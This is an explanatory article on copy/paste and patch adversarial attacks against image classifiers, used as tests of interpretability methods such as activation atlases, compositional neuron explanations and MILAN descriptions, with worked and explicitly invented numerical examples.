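# Copy/paste and feature-level adversarial attacks as tests of vision model interpretations

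## How pasting an object into a picture can test an explanation of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "grey whale" or "toaster". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs, so no programmer specifies which visual properties separate one class from another. Researchers have therefore built methods for inspecting a trained network and producing an interpretation, or explanation, which is a claim in words or pictures about which features of an image the classifier relies on. A feature is a visual property that the network responds to, such as stripes, fur or a round metallic object.

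Explanations of this kind are easy to produce but hard to check, and a copy/paste attack is one way to check them. The experimenter picks an object that should push the classifier towards a particular wrong class if the explanation is right, pastes a photograph of it into a picture of something else, and runs the classifier on the result. For example, pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale can make the classifier label the picture "great white shark".

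### From pixels to confidences

Many of the classifiers in these experiments were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and have 1,000 output classes. The network receives an image as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer then computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, each layer runs the same set of detectors at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways to inspect the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, describes the result as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions of the cube correspond to position in the image, and the third corresponds to the detectors, or channels. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position. Strictly, a neuron is one cell of this cube, but writers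 often use "neuron" for a whole channel because the detector is the same everywhere. A "fur neuron" is then a detector whose activation is high wherever the picture contains fur. Detectors in early layers respond to edges, and those in later layers respond to more elaborate shapes and parts of objects.

The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, treats a logit as the evidence for its class. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into shares that add up to 1:

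confidence of class k = exp(logit of k) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Confidence means only this share. A classifier that outputs 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.

An invented classifier has three classes: water tower, lighthouse and silo. For a photograph of a water tower, it computes logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax turns these into confidences of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded), and the output label is "water tower". If something covers part of the tower and lowers its logit to 4 without changing the other two, the confidence in "lighthouse" more than doubles, to 0.26, although the evidence for a lighthouse has not changed. As *Feature Visualization* points out, the easiest way to raise a class's softmax probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. This complicates the experiments, because a pasted object always covers something and can therefore raise a class's confidence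 without adding evidence for it.

### Two kinds of explanation

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's output. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. One simple way to compute it uses the gradient, which measures how much the output for a class would change if each pixel value changed slightly. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Liu, Du and colleagues approximate the output f for class c near an image x₀ as f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w is the gradient at x₀. Pixels with large entries in w matter most to the output near x₀.

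Other methods divide up the output itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used one that passes the output back through the model until every pixel has a score and the scores sum to the output. They applied it to two classifiers with similar reputations on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that feeds statistics of local image patches to a linear classifier. On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap covered the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text naming the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's evidence for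 "horse" weakened significantly, while the network's output barely changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's label changed from "car" to "horse".

A feature visualization is an image optimized to excite a chosen neuron, activation pattern or class output, so it concerns part of the network rather than a single photograph. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation, then makes a small change in that direction. Without constraints, this produces mostly high-frequency static, so researchers add some, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels or a small random shift and rotation at each step.

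In *Feature Visualization*, an image optimized for one GoogLeNet neuron showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimized several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ from each other. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward. Fur texture was a better description of what the neuron detected, and photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated features, are called polysemantic, and no short phrase describes them well.

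A heatmap marks a place in the image, but a person has to identify what is there, such as a "source tag". A feature visualization shows what kind of image activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron counts towards any particular class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines the two by estimating each neuron's effect on a class as its activation times the rate at which the class's output rises with that activation. This produces claims such as "the floppy-ear detector contributed to the label 'Labrador retriever'". In each case, a person has to describe a picture in words, and the description may be wrong.

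### Noise, patches and pasted objects

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose any wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would make the network give that label. This is a targeted attack because it aims at one chosen class. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In their printed examples for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the network labels every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion is about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

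The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Optimized noise roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero on the networks it was made for. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the output changes roughly in proportion to each number, tiny changes to all of them in the right directions add up to a large change in the output.

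The gradient gives the "right direction" and also yields the simplest attribution maps. Liu and colleagues point out that the vector w, which marks the important pixels, also marks the most effective way to change the output by small steps. So when such an attack works, it confirms that the gradient was useful for changing the output, but it doesn't confirm any explanation a person has drawn from the heatmap.

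People also usually can't learn much by looking at the noise itself. One common account, summarised in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), is that the noise alters "non-robust" features, which are patterns in the data that are highly predictive for a network but meaningless to a human. People may be able to recognise more than this account suggests. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations computed from several networks for one image can bring out a recognisable shape, in one case a frog. When the researchers subtracted that shape from the photograph, a network labelled the result "African chameleon" with confidence 0.81. But averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each network, so it is less useful to someone who wants to know about one classifier in particular.

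The second attack makes a visible change to the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimized the pixels of a small sticker, or patch, to maximize the average log-probability of a target class over many training photographs and many positions, rotations and sizes of the patch. Because the optimizer cannot tune the patch to any one scene, the result is universal, meaning that it works on images of any class. The researchers trained one patch against five ImageNet networks together, with "toaster" as the target class, and printed it. A classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with confidence 0.97, but "toaster" with confidence 0.99 when the patch lay beside the banana.

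Brown and colleagues also inserted an ordinary picture of a toaster at random places in random photographs, and it did much worse than the optimized patches. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) later found a more extreme version of this result in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. When they used natural images of the target class as patches against another ImageNet network, the mean confidence in that class was 0.0024. A plain photograph of the target therefore mostly lacks whatever makes an optimized patch effective. Brown and colleagues suspected that the patch works by being more salient than any real object, because a training photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most prominent item. This is a plausible explanation of why patches work in general, but it reveals very little about how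 the network recognizes toasters. Patches made this way tend to consist of fine, busy patterns without coherent objects, as Casper and colleagues observed of one that made a network classify bees as flies, and nobody can identify which part of the pattern causes the error.

Liu and colleagues describe any patch as replacing the pixels inside a masked region of an image and leaving the rest unchanged. For Brown's sticker, an optimizer produces the new pixels. A copy/paste attack also replaces a region, but the new pixels come from a photograph of a real object, and the resulting error must be one that a person would not expect from that object. Because the experimenter cannot tune the pixels until the attack works, they have to choose what to paste, which requires a describable idea of what the classifier relies on.

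Casper and colleagues used pasting to test an explanation of their own attacks. They had used an image generator to make patches that caused a network to classify bees as flies. The patches showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network counts a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. Because an optimizer had produced the patches, they might instead have worked through what the researchers called "hidden motifs", patterns no one had noticed. A photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles but nothing added by an optimizer, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee that the network had classified correctly with confidence 0.55. The network then classified the picture as a fly with confidence 0.97.

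### The test in four steps

Suppose that a feature visualization for one neuron in the invented classifier from above is full of red and white bands, and that attribution links this neuron to the class "lighthouse".

1. State the explanation so that it could turn out false. Here: red and white bands count as evidence for "lighthouse", whatever object they are on.
2. Derive which object should cause which error. A red-and-white striped scarf has the bands and is plainly no lighthouse, so it should turn pictures of water towers (the source class) into "lighthouse" (the target class). Pasting in a lighthouse would be no test, since the label "lighthouse" would then be partly correct.
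3. Paste the scarf into a photograph of a water tower, run the classifier, and record the output before and after.
4. Repeat with a control patch, an image of the same size in the same place that lacks the feature in question. A plain grey scarf will do, or a square of random noise.

The outcome might look like this. All the numbers are made up, and the silo's logit is 1 throughout.

| Photograph of a water tower | Logit, water tower | Logit, lighthouse | Confidence, water tower | Confidence, lighthouse |
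|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 5 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| with striped scarf | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| with grey scarf | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| with square of noise | 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The striped scarf produces the predicted error by raising the lighthouse logit from 3 to 6. The grey scarf also raises the confidence in "lighthouse", from 0.12 to 0.26, but only because it hides part of the tower, and the lighthouse logit stays at 3. If the grey scarf had also raised that logit to 6, the label would still have changed, but the stripes would not have been the cause.

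## The activation atlas and the baseball that turns a whale into a shark

The test with the striped scarf began from an explanation that already named red and white bands, but with a real network, someone first has to find a feature worth testing. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features that one network responds to and used the map to choose objects to paste. The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. *Summit* (2019), which presents another tool for visualizing this network, gives the network's top-5 accuracy as 89.5%, meaning that the correct class was among the five with the highest confidence for about nine photographs in ten.

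### Mapping a layer

A picture of a single neuron doesn't show how the network combines it with others. Carter and colleagues compare looking at single neurons to studying the letters of the alphabet without seeing any words. A few hundred neurons can fire together in too many combinations for anyone to look through, so the researchers collected combinations that real photographs produce.

InceptionV1 has nine main layers, named from mixed3a to mixed5b. In each, the activations of all the neurons at one image position form an activation vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. The researchers ran one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges. They later found that 100,000 were often enough. They then used UMAP, an algorithm that lays the vectors out as points on a plane and keeps many of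 the similar ones close together. They drew a grid over this layout, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. The result is an activation atlas, a sheet of small pictures called icons, on which neighbours tend to look alike.

To draw an icon, an optimizer searches for an image whose activation vector h resembles the cell's average v. The usual score is the dot product h · v, the sum of the products of matching entries. Carter and colleagues multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

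score = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which adopted the recipe, uses n = 4. In a layer with only two neurons and an average of v = (1, 1), the vector (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 with v, while (1, 1) has only 2, even though (3, 0) doesn't activate the second neuron. With the cosine factor, the scores become 0.75 and 2. The icon therefore tends to show the mixture of neurons in v rather than only the neuron that is easiest to excite.

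To find out which classes each cell favours, the researchers also computed an attribution vector for every activation vector, with one entry per class. Each entry estimates how much the activation vector raised or lowered that class's logit. As in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the estimate multiplies each neuron's activation by the change in the logit per unit of that activation, and here the products are summed over all the neurons. For example, suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 3, and the logit for "great white shark" changes by 0.5, 1.0 and −0.2 per unit of each. The attribution to "great white shark" is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.0 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Averaging the attribution vectors within a cell gives the classes that the cell tends to support.

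Attribution is measured on logits, so softmax does not distort it. The estimate's accuracy depends on the layer. The logits depend linearly on the activations in mixed5b, the last of the nine layers, so the calculation there is straightforward. For earlier layers, it is a linear approximation of all the later computation, and in the earliest layers the averages are so small that a cell's top class is fairly arbitrary.

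In the atlas of mixed4c, about halfway through the network, one region contains animal heads. The regions below it show fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, and finally beaches and open water. The water cells support "starfish" and "sea lion", although their icons contain no animals. In the next layer, mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" form clusters of windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". This sharing is reasonable because both vehicles have windows, but it becomes a weakness when the network shares a feature between things that a person would never confuse.

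### Choosing what to paste

To look for such cases, Carter and colleagues reduced the atlas to the activations that matter for a single class. One filter keeps only activations whose strongest attribution is to that class. For "snorkel", this leaves ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks, but it removes fish, which often appear with snorkelers but may contribute more to another class. The researchers could instead keep every activation with a large attribution to "snorkel", even if it supports another class more. The second filter is better suited to finding copy/paste attacks, because the pasted object belongs to another class and its activation will usually support that class most.

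They then plot two related classes together. An icon's horizontal position is its attribution to one class minus its attribution to the other, and t-SNE, an algorithm similar to UMAP, groups similar icons vertically. Icons at the far edges are candidates for pasting, but an icon can be near an edge mostly because of evidence against the other class. For instance, if the activation from the example above has an attribution of −1.0 to "grey whale", the difference is 1.4, which places it well over on the shark side even though most of that distance comes from evidence against the whale.

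The researchers first compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The snorkel side showed clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, whose activation was also strongly attributed to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network seems to use its locomotive detectors to find a diver's air tanks, and tested this by adding a locomotive to a photograph labelled "snorkel". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, "scuba diver" was still among the top five classes when the locomotive filled nearly half the picture. The article mistakenly says the starting photograph showed a scuba diver, which would have made that result unremarkable.

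The best-known example comes from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". The activations that support the shark include the expected water and triangular fins, but also an icon that looks like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues thought it detected both this stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. The icon also appears in mixed5b, where its highest attributions are to various balls, with "baseball" first. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label became "baseball".

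The effect of size fits the explanation. If the detector pushes up both logits, and "baseball" more than "great white shark", the shark can win only while the ball is small, because the water and the fin in the photograph have already given it a head start. Some made-up logits for a classifier with just these three classes show how this could happen:

| Photograph of a grey whale | Logit, grey whale | Logit, great white shark | Logit, baseball | Output label |
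|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 8 | 6 | 0 | grey whale |
| with small baseball | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6 | great white shark |
| with large baseball | 6 | 9.5 | 12 | baseball |

The large ball adds more evidence for the shark than the small one does, but the attack fails because the network now labels the image a baseball, which is correct for the pasted object. A single trial with a large patch could therefore make a sound explanation look wrong. The flip from whale to shark also means less if the original photograph already looks like a shark. According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a WIRED article, the whale photograph that co-author Chris Olah used in a demonstration showed a fin in murky water, and the journalist watching could not tell which animal it belonged to. The network needed only a little more evidence to change its label for such a picture. *Diagnostics for Deep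 Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), which automated the search for things to paste, likewise reports that the attacks are much easier between related classes.

For "frying pan" and "wok", the clearest difference was in the food. An icon on the wok side resembled noodles and had a strong attribution to "carbonara", so the researchers added an inset of noodles to a photograph of a frying pan. The inset lowered confidence in "frying pan" less than the other patches lowered confidence in their source classes. Carter and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since the noodle icons lay nearer the centre of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller. With only three pairs, this is weak evidence for the attribution estimates, but the strength of an effect is harder to predict by luck than its direction.

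### Ten patches on a thousand photographs

A single success could be a fluke, or the network may have been close to misclassifying that photograph anyway. The researchers therefore assembled ten patches for each attack, including the one they had already tried, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners for each image, and the most effective patch size, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

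Success rates vary widely around these averages. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a post by Olah and Ludwig Schubert, reports that noodles in the corner of a picture fool the network 45% of the time, while some attacks that exploit an overloaded detector succeed up to 93% of the time. Since the average is near one half, other attacks must do much worse.

As a control, Carter and colleagues compared each attack with a patch of random noise. This accounts for the effect of covering part of the picture, and for photographs that the network mistook for the target class even without a patch, since those would count as "flipped" under the noise patch too.

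The comparison is fair only if the noise patch is tried in as many corners as the baseball. If a noise patch flipped 5% of images from any one corner, and the corners were independent, choosing the best of four would flip about 19% with the same patch. The 2 in 5 figure is therefore safer to rely on, and 1 in 2 is better read as what an attacker could achieve with some freedom to adjust the picture.

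Random noise is also a fairly weak comparison. It can show that the baseball does more than cover up the whale, but not that the stitching changes the label. A tennis ball or a plain white ball of the same size would test this better, particularly since the activation in question supports many kinds of ball. If those balls flipped the label as often, the part of the explanation about seams and teeth would be wrong, even though the attack works.

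### Two reasons for the same kind of error

Carter and colleagues attribute the locomotive and baseball errors to "multi-use" features, detectors that respond to very different concepts that look alike. A locomotive's boiler and an air tank are both rounded metal, and a baseball's seam and a shark's mouth both have red or pink next to white. Such a detector resembles a polysemantic neuron, but it can be a combination of many neurons, and its concepts look more alike than the cats and car bodies that one polysemantic neuron responds to. Carter (2019), announcing the work on Google's research blog, calls the baseball case a shortcut that conflates the stitching with the shark's open mouth.

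The researchers think the noodle error has a different cause. The detector responds to noodles, as its icon suggests, but the network wrongly counts noodles as evidence for "wok". Carter and colleagues guess that the training photographs include more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Olah and Schubert find this case particularly interesting because the network has learned to rely on something that often accompanies a wok but doesn't make a pan a wok. They see a structural similarity to errors of fairness and bias.

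Both diagnoses predict that the pasted object will produce the target class, so a successful attack doesn't distinguish between them, but the training photographs can help. Counting how often noodles appear with each kind of pan would confirm or refute the guess about woks, whereas hardly any pictures of great white sharks can contain a baseball. The remedies would also differ. Adding photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken the noodle attack. For the baseball, training would have to reward the network for distinguishing seams from teeth, and ordinary pictures of whales, sharks and baseball games don't do that.

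### How far the atlas can guide an attack

Many comparisons between classes yield no patch of this kind, and Carter and colleagues warn that pasting in the object an icon resembles sometimes has no effect. They also tested only one network. The success rates therefore describe a few attacks that the researchers selected, and don't show how often an idea taken from an atlas will work. The researchers concede that another method would probably be better for finding such patches systematically, and visualizing a class's output directly can also suggest patches to try. They credit the atlas with revealing these patches before anyone knew to look for them.

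An atlas contains only activations from the sampled photographs, and it does not show how features combine. A baseball next to a whale is a new combination, so a reader can get the idea of adding a baseball from the atlas but cannot use it to predict how the network will respond. Carter and colleagues found that averaging can hide important features if the grid size is badly chosen. A cell might also average two groups of activations that are close together only in the layout, and its icon would then look like a hybrid that matches no single photograph's activations. UMAP and t-SNE can produce different layouts, so the choice between them can affect which activations are averaged together.

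The researchers also tried grouping the activations with standard clustering algorithms, but rejected the results partly because the icons looked worse and were harder to interpret. That is sensible for a visual tool, but it favours pictures that seem meaningful. In the WIRED article, Olah raised the risk of "fooling yourself" when doing this work. Pasting the object into an image offers some protection, because the classifier's output does not depend on how convincing the icon looked. But a person still chooses the object based on what they see in the icon. The journalist thought the shark icon could show rows of white teeth and gums, or the seams of a baseball. Someone who saw only teeth would have found nothing odd and had no reason to try a baseball.

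## Neuron descriptions used to choose what to paste

A person has to name the features in an activation atlas, and two people may name the same feature differently, for example as teeth or as seams. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates this step by comparing the image regions where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled, and picking the label that fits best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the labels from single concepts to logical formulas and used the formulas to decide how to alter a photograph. For images, they mainly studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as "corridor" and "swimming hole".

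### From a neuron to a formula

The labelled photographs come from ADE20k, a set of scenes in which annotators marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,105 concepts. These include whole scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. Network dissection then takes four steps:

1. Run the photographs through the network and record one neuron's activation at every position. This map is coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it by interpolation until there is one value per pixel.
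2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed across the whole dataset. The pixels above it form the neuron's mask.
3. Compare the mask with the pixels of each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one.
4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU.

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels and "water" covers 300, 80 of them inside the mask. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 pixels, so the IoU is 80 ÷ 320 = 0.25. If 180 of the water pixels are blue and only 5 of those are inside the mask, then "water AND NOT blue" covers the other 120 water pixels, 75 of them inside the mask. Its IoU is 75 ÷ (100 + 120 − 75) ≈ 0.52. These numbers are invented, but Mu and Andreas did find a neuron whose best short formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

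Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search starts from the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten results with the highest IoU, and repeats. On the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron that network dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Its ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17.

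Some of this rise is automatic, because a search that can combine more concepts has more chances to fit the mask. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can inflate the IoU, and they also measured the fit in other ways. For the same kind of network, formulas of up to three concepts covered on average only 15% of the pixels in a neuron's mask, so most of what strongly activates a typical neuron lies outside its formula. Part of this mismatch arises because the activation map is too coarse to follow an object's outline.

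Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. The meaningful ones include 28 neurons whose concepts look alike but have little else in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe a detector of vertical rails, which the annotators had no label for. A copy/paste attack can exploit either kind, because one neuron responds to things that a person would consider different.

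### From a formula to a predicted error

A formula lists what activates a neuron, but an attack also needs to know which classes the neuron supports. In the last convolutional layer, this is easy to read off. ResNet-18 averages each neuron's activations over the image, and each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 averages plus a constant. A single neuron's effect on a class is therefore:

change in logit = weight × change in average activation

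The formula describing a neuron suggests what to paste to change its activation, and the neuron's output weights show which class scores will rise or fall. One neuron that contributes to "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, so adding an igloo should push other scenes towards that class. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the model's label changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

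The equation is exact for this neuron, but the igloo also changes the activations of the other 511, so the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. With an invented weight of 0.4 between the neuron and "clean room", the numbers might be:

| Photograph of a corridor | Average activation of the neuron | Logit, clean room | Logit, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| with igloo | 3.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

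The neuron adds 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2 to the logit for "clean room", and other neurons add the remaining 0.8. If the igloo had left the neuron's activation at 0.5 and the label had changed anyway, the attack would have succeeded for some other reason. Checking only the label would miss this, so a careful test would also record the neuron's activation.

Because the network averages each neuron's activation over the image, a small patch has little effect. An igloo that activates the neuron over a fortieth of the picture raises the average a quarter as much as one that activates it equally strongly over a tenth. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of their pasted objects, and the network kept the original class when the object was too small. Above that size, the igloo changed the prediction quite reliably. But these trials all used the igloo itself. A plain white shape of the same size would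 have been a useful control, because clean rooms tend to be white and the network may respond to any bright, smooth surface.

Another attack lowers a neuron's activation instead of raising it. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". When the researchers made the water in a swimming hole blue, the label changed to "grotto". The formula and the weight predict that "swimming hole" will lose evidence, but not that "grotto" will replace it. "Grotto" may have won because it was already the runner-up, or because blue water raises its score through other neurons.

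The fire-escape attack was less dependable. The researchers pasted a cradle, which fits the detector of vertical rails, into a street scene, and the label changed to "fire escape" only at some sizes and positions. They also pasted laundry machines into a forest path to get "viaduct", but some placements gave "aqueduct" instead. These placements strictly failed, but aqueducts and viaducts both have rows of arches, so the result is still consistent with an explanation based on shape.

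Mu and Andreas then tried their altered pictures on three other networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The blue water led many of the networks to predict "grotto", which they take as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo error did not carry over, so they regard it as specific to ResNet-18.

The attack that carried over to other networks may be the weaker confirmation, because the formula describes one neuron in one network. If networks with quite different neurons make the same error, the colour of the water may be a cue that any network would pick up from these photographs. The attack might then have worked even if the formula were wrong. The igloo error depends on something specific to ResNet-18, as the explanation implies.

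The paper reports no overall success rate for its image attacks, so readers can't tell how many formulas led to a pasted object that had no effect. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or the absence of a formula as proof that the network doesn't encode it.

### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

A formula can contain only concepts that the annotators labelled. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction with MILAN, which describes neurons in free text. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is high. A captioning model then proposes phrases for what these regions have in common. To train this model, the researchers showed online workers such sets of regions from about 20,000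 neurons in seven networks. Three workers per neuron each summarized its set in one sentence.

Captioning models tend to favour vague phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN therefore ranks each phrase d for a set of regions E by:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that they would use d for any neuron. If "objects" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, and "animals and vehicles" has 0.08 and 0.0005, their scores with natural logarithms are −1.70 and −1.01. The more specific phrase scores higher even though it is slightly less likely for these regions.

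Hernandez and colleagues compared the results with the workers' sentences using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. On networks left out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, network dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas no more than 0.03. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method, reports only a slightly higher average than MILAN, 0.382 against 0.362.

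These scores are a poor guide to which description would lead to a better attack. They are higher for text that resembles a person's sentence about the same few images, which puts a formula at a disadvantage. They also don't test how the neuron responds to new images. MILAN's descriptions can also omit what an attacker needs, as when it described a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.

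To find neurons worth attacking, the researchers looked for descriptions whose words differ most in meaning. One such description, of a neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, mentioned both animals and vehicles. The neuron feeds directly into the output layer and strongly influences "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers chose three photographs containing neither animals nor vehicles and pasted an object that the neuron should respond to into each one. They report that the network chose a class unrelated to the pasted object every time. In their main example, pasting in a military half-track produced "amphibian", which they count as an animal.

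That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full name of this ImageNet class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and salamanders have their own classes. The network therefore mistook one kind of military vehicle for another, which is unsurprising and could happen without a neuron that mixes up animals and vehicles. A vehicle classified as "hermit crab" would be better evidence. Three pictures chosen for one neuron also cannot show how often MILAN's descriptions lead to a successful attack.

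A larger experiment in the same paper used words instead of objects. It imitates an attack on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, in which writing "iPod" on an apple makes the network classify it as an iPod. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They tested it on 1,000 images with a random class name in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

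According to MILAN's descriptions, 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined responded to text. The researchers deleted these in order, starting with those whose removal least affected accuracy on ordinary validation images. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they ranked all the neurons the same way, without using the descriptions, the gain was less than one point.

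The deletions support the descriptions more strongly than the three pasted objects do, because the researchers changed the neurons themselves and measured the effect on many images. But the deletions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting. When they used only validation images to decide, they deleted 8 neurons and accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

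### What the descriptions leave out

Both methods describe a neuron by its highest activations, but the average that feeds into a logit also includes the lower ones. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula to describe each range. In the lowest range, 93% of the sampled neurons received generic formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. No sampled neurons received generic formulas in the highest two ranges. Formulas for the two ranges in between often named general things such as buildings or sky, and became more specific as the activation rose.

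For one neuron, different activation ranges matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. They stress that such judgements are subjective. Even so, a pasted object could change a logit through moderate activations that the usual formula does not describe. An attack might then succeed even if the object lacks the feature in the formula, or fail because the object also hides something that was moderately activating the neuron.

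La Rosa and colleagues also ran a test closer to pasting. They hid everything in a photograph except the regions that matched a neuron's description, and measured how similar the neuron's activations remained, with 1 meaning the same pattern. Single concepts scored 0.62 on average and three-concept formulas 0.57. This small difference means little because the scores varied a lot between neurons. Still, the formulas' higher IoU did not make them better at identifying the parts of an image that activate a neuron.

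The wording of a formula also depends on who labels the photographs. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match any concepts a user lists. The formulas fitted about as well as before, but in the highest range of activations only 56% of the labels matched those from human annotation. Some differences, such as "CD player" versus "video player", would hardly matter to someone choosing what to paste, but others would, such as when the model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A study with 100 participants did not settle which labels are better, because formulas from both sources received the same average rating, 3.53 out of 5, for how well their concepts matched the active regions.

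La Rosa and Gilpin also warn against labelling neurons with photographs from an unrelated dataset. When they used ADE20k on a network trained to tell bird species apart, one formula included "pool table" and had an IoU of 0.328, although the training photographs contain no pool tables. They treat such labels as artefacts, which is reasonable when the aim is to understand how the network recognizes birds. But the label is promising for a copy/paste attack, because it identifies an unexpected object that does activate the neuron. Testing the attack would still require pasting a pool table next to a bird and checking whether the classifier errs.

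Finally, beam search may miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU under the same restrictions on its form. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in fit was small. On the ResNet-18 neurons where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

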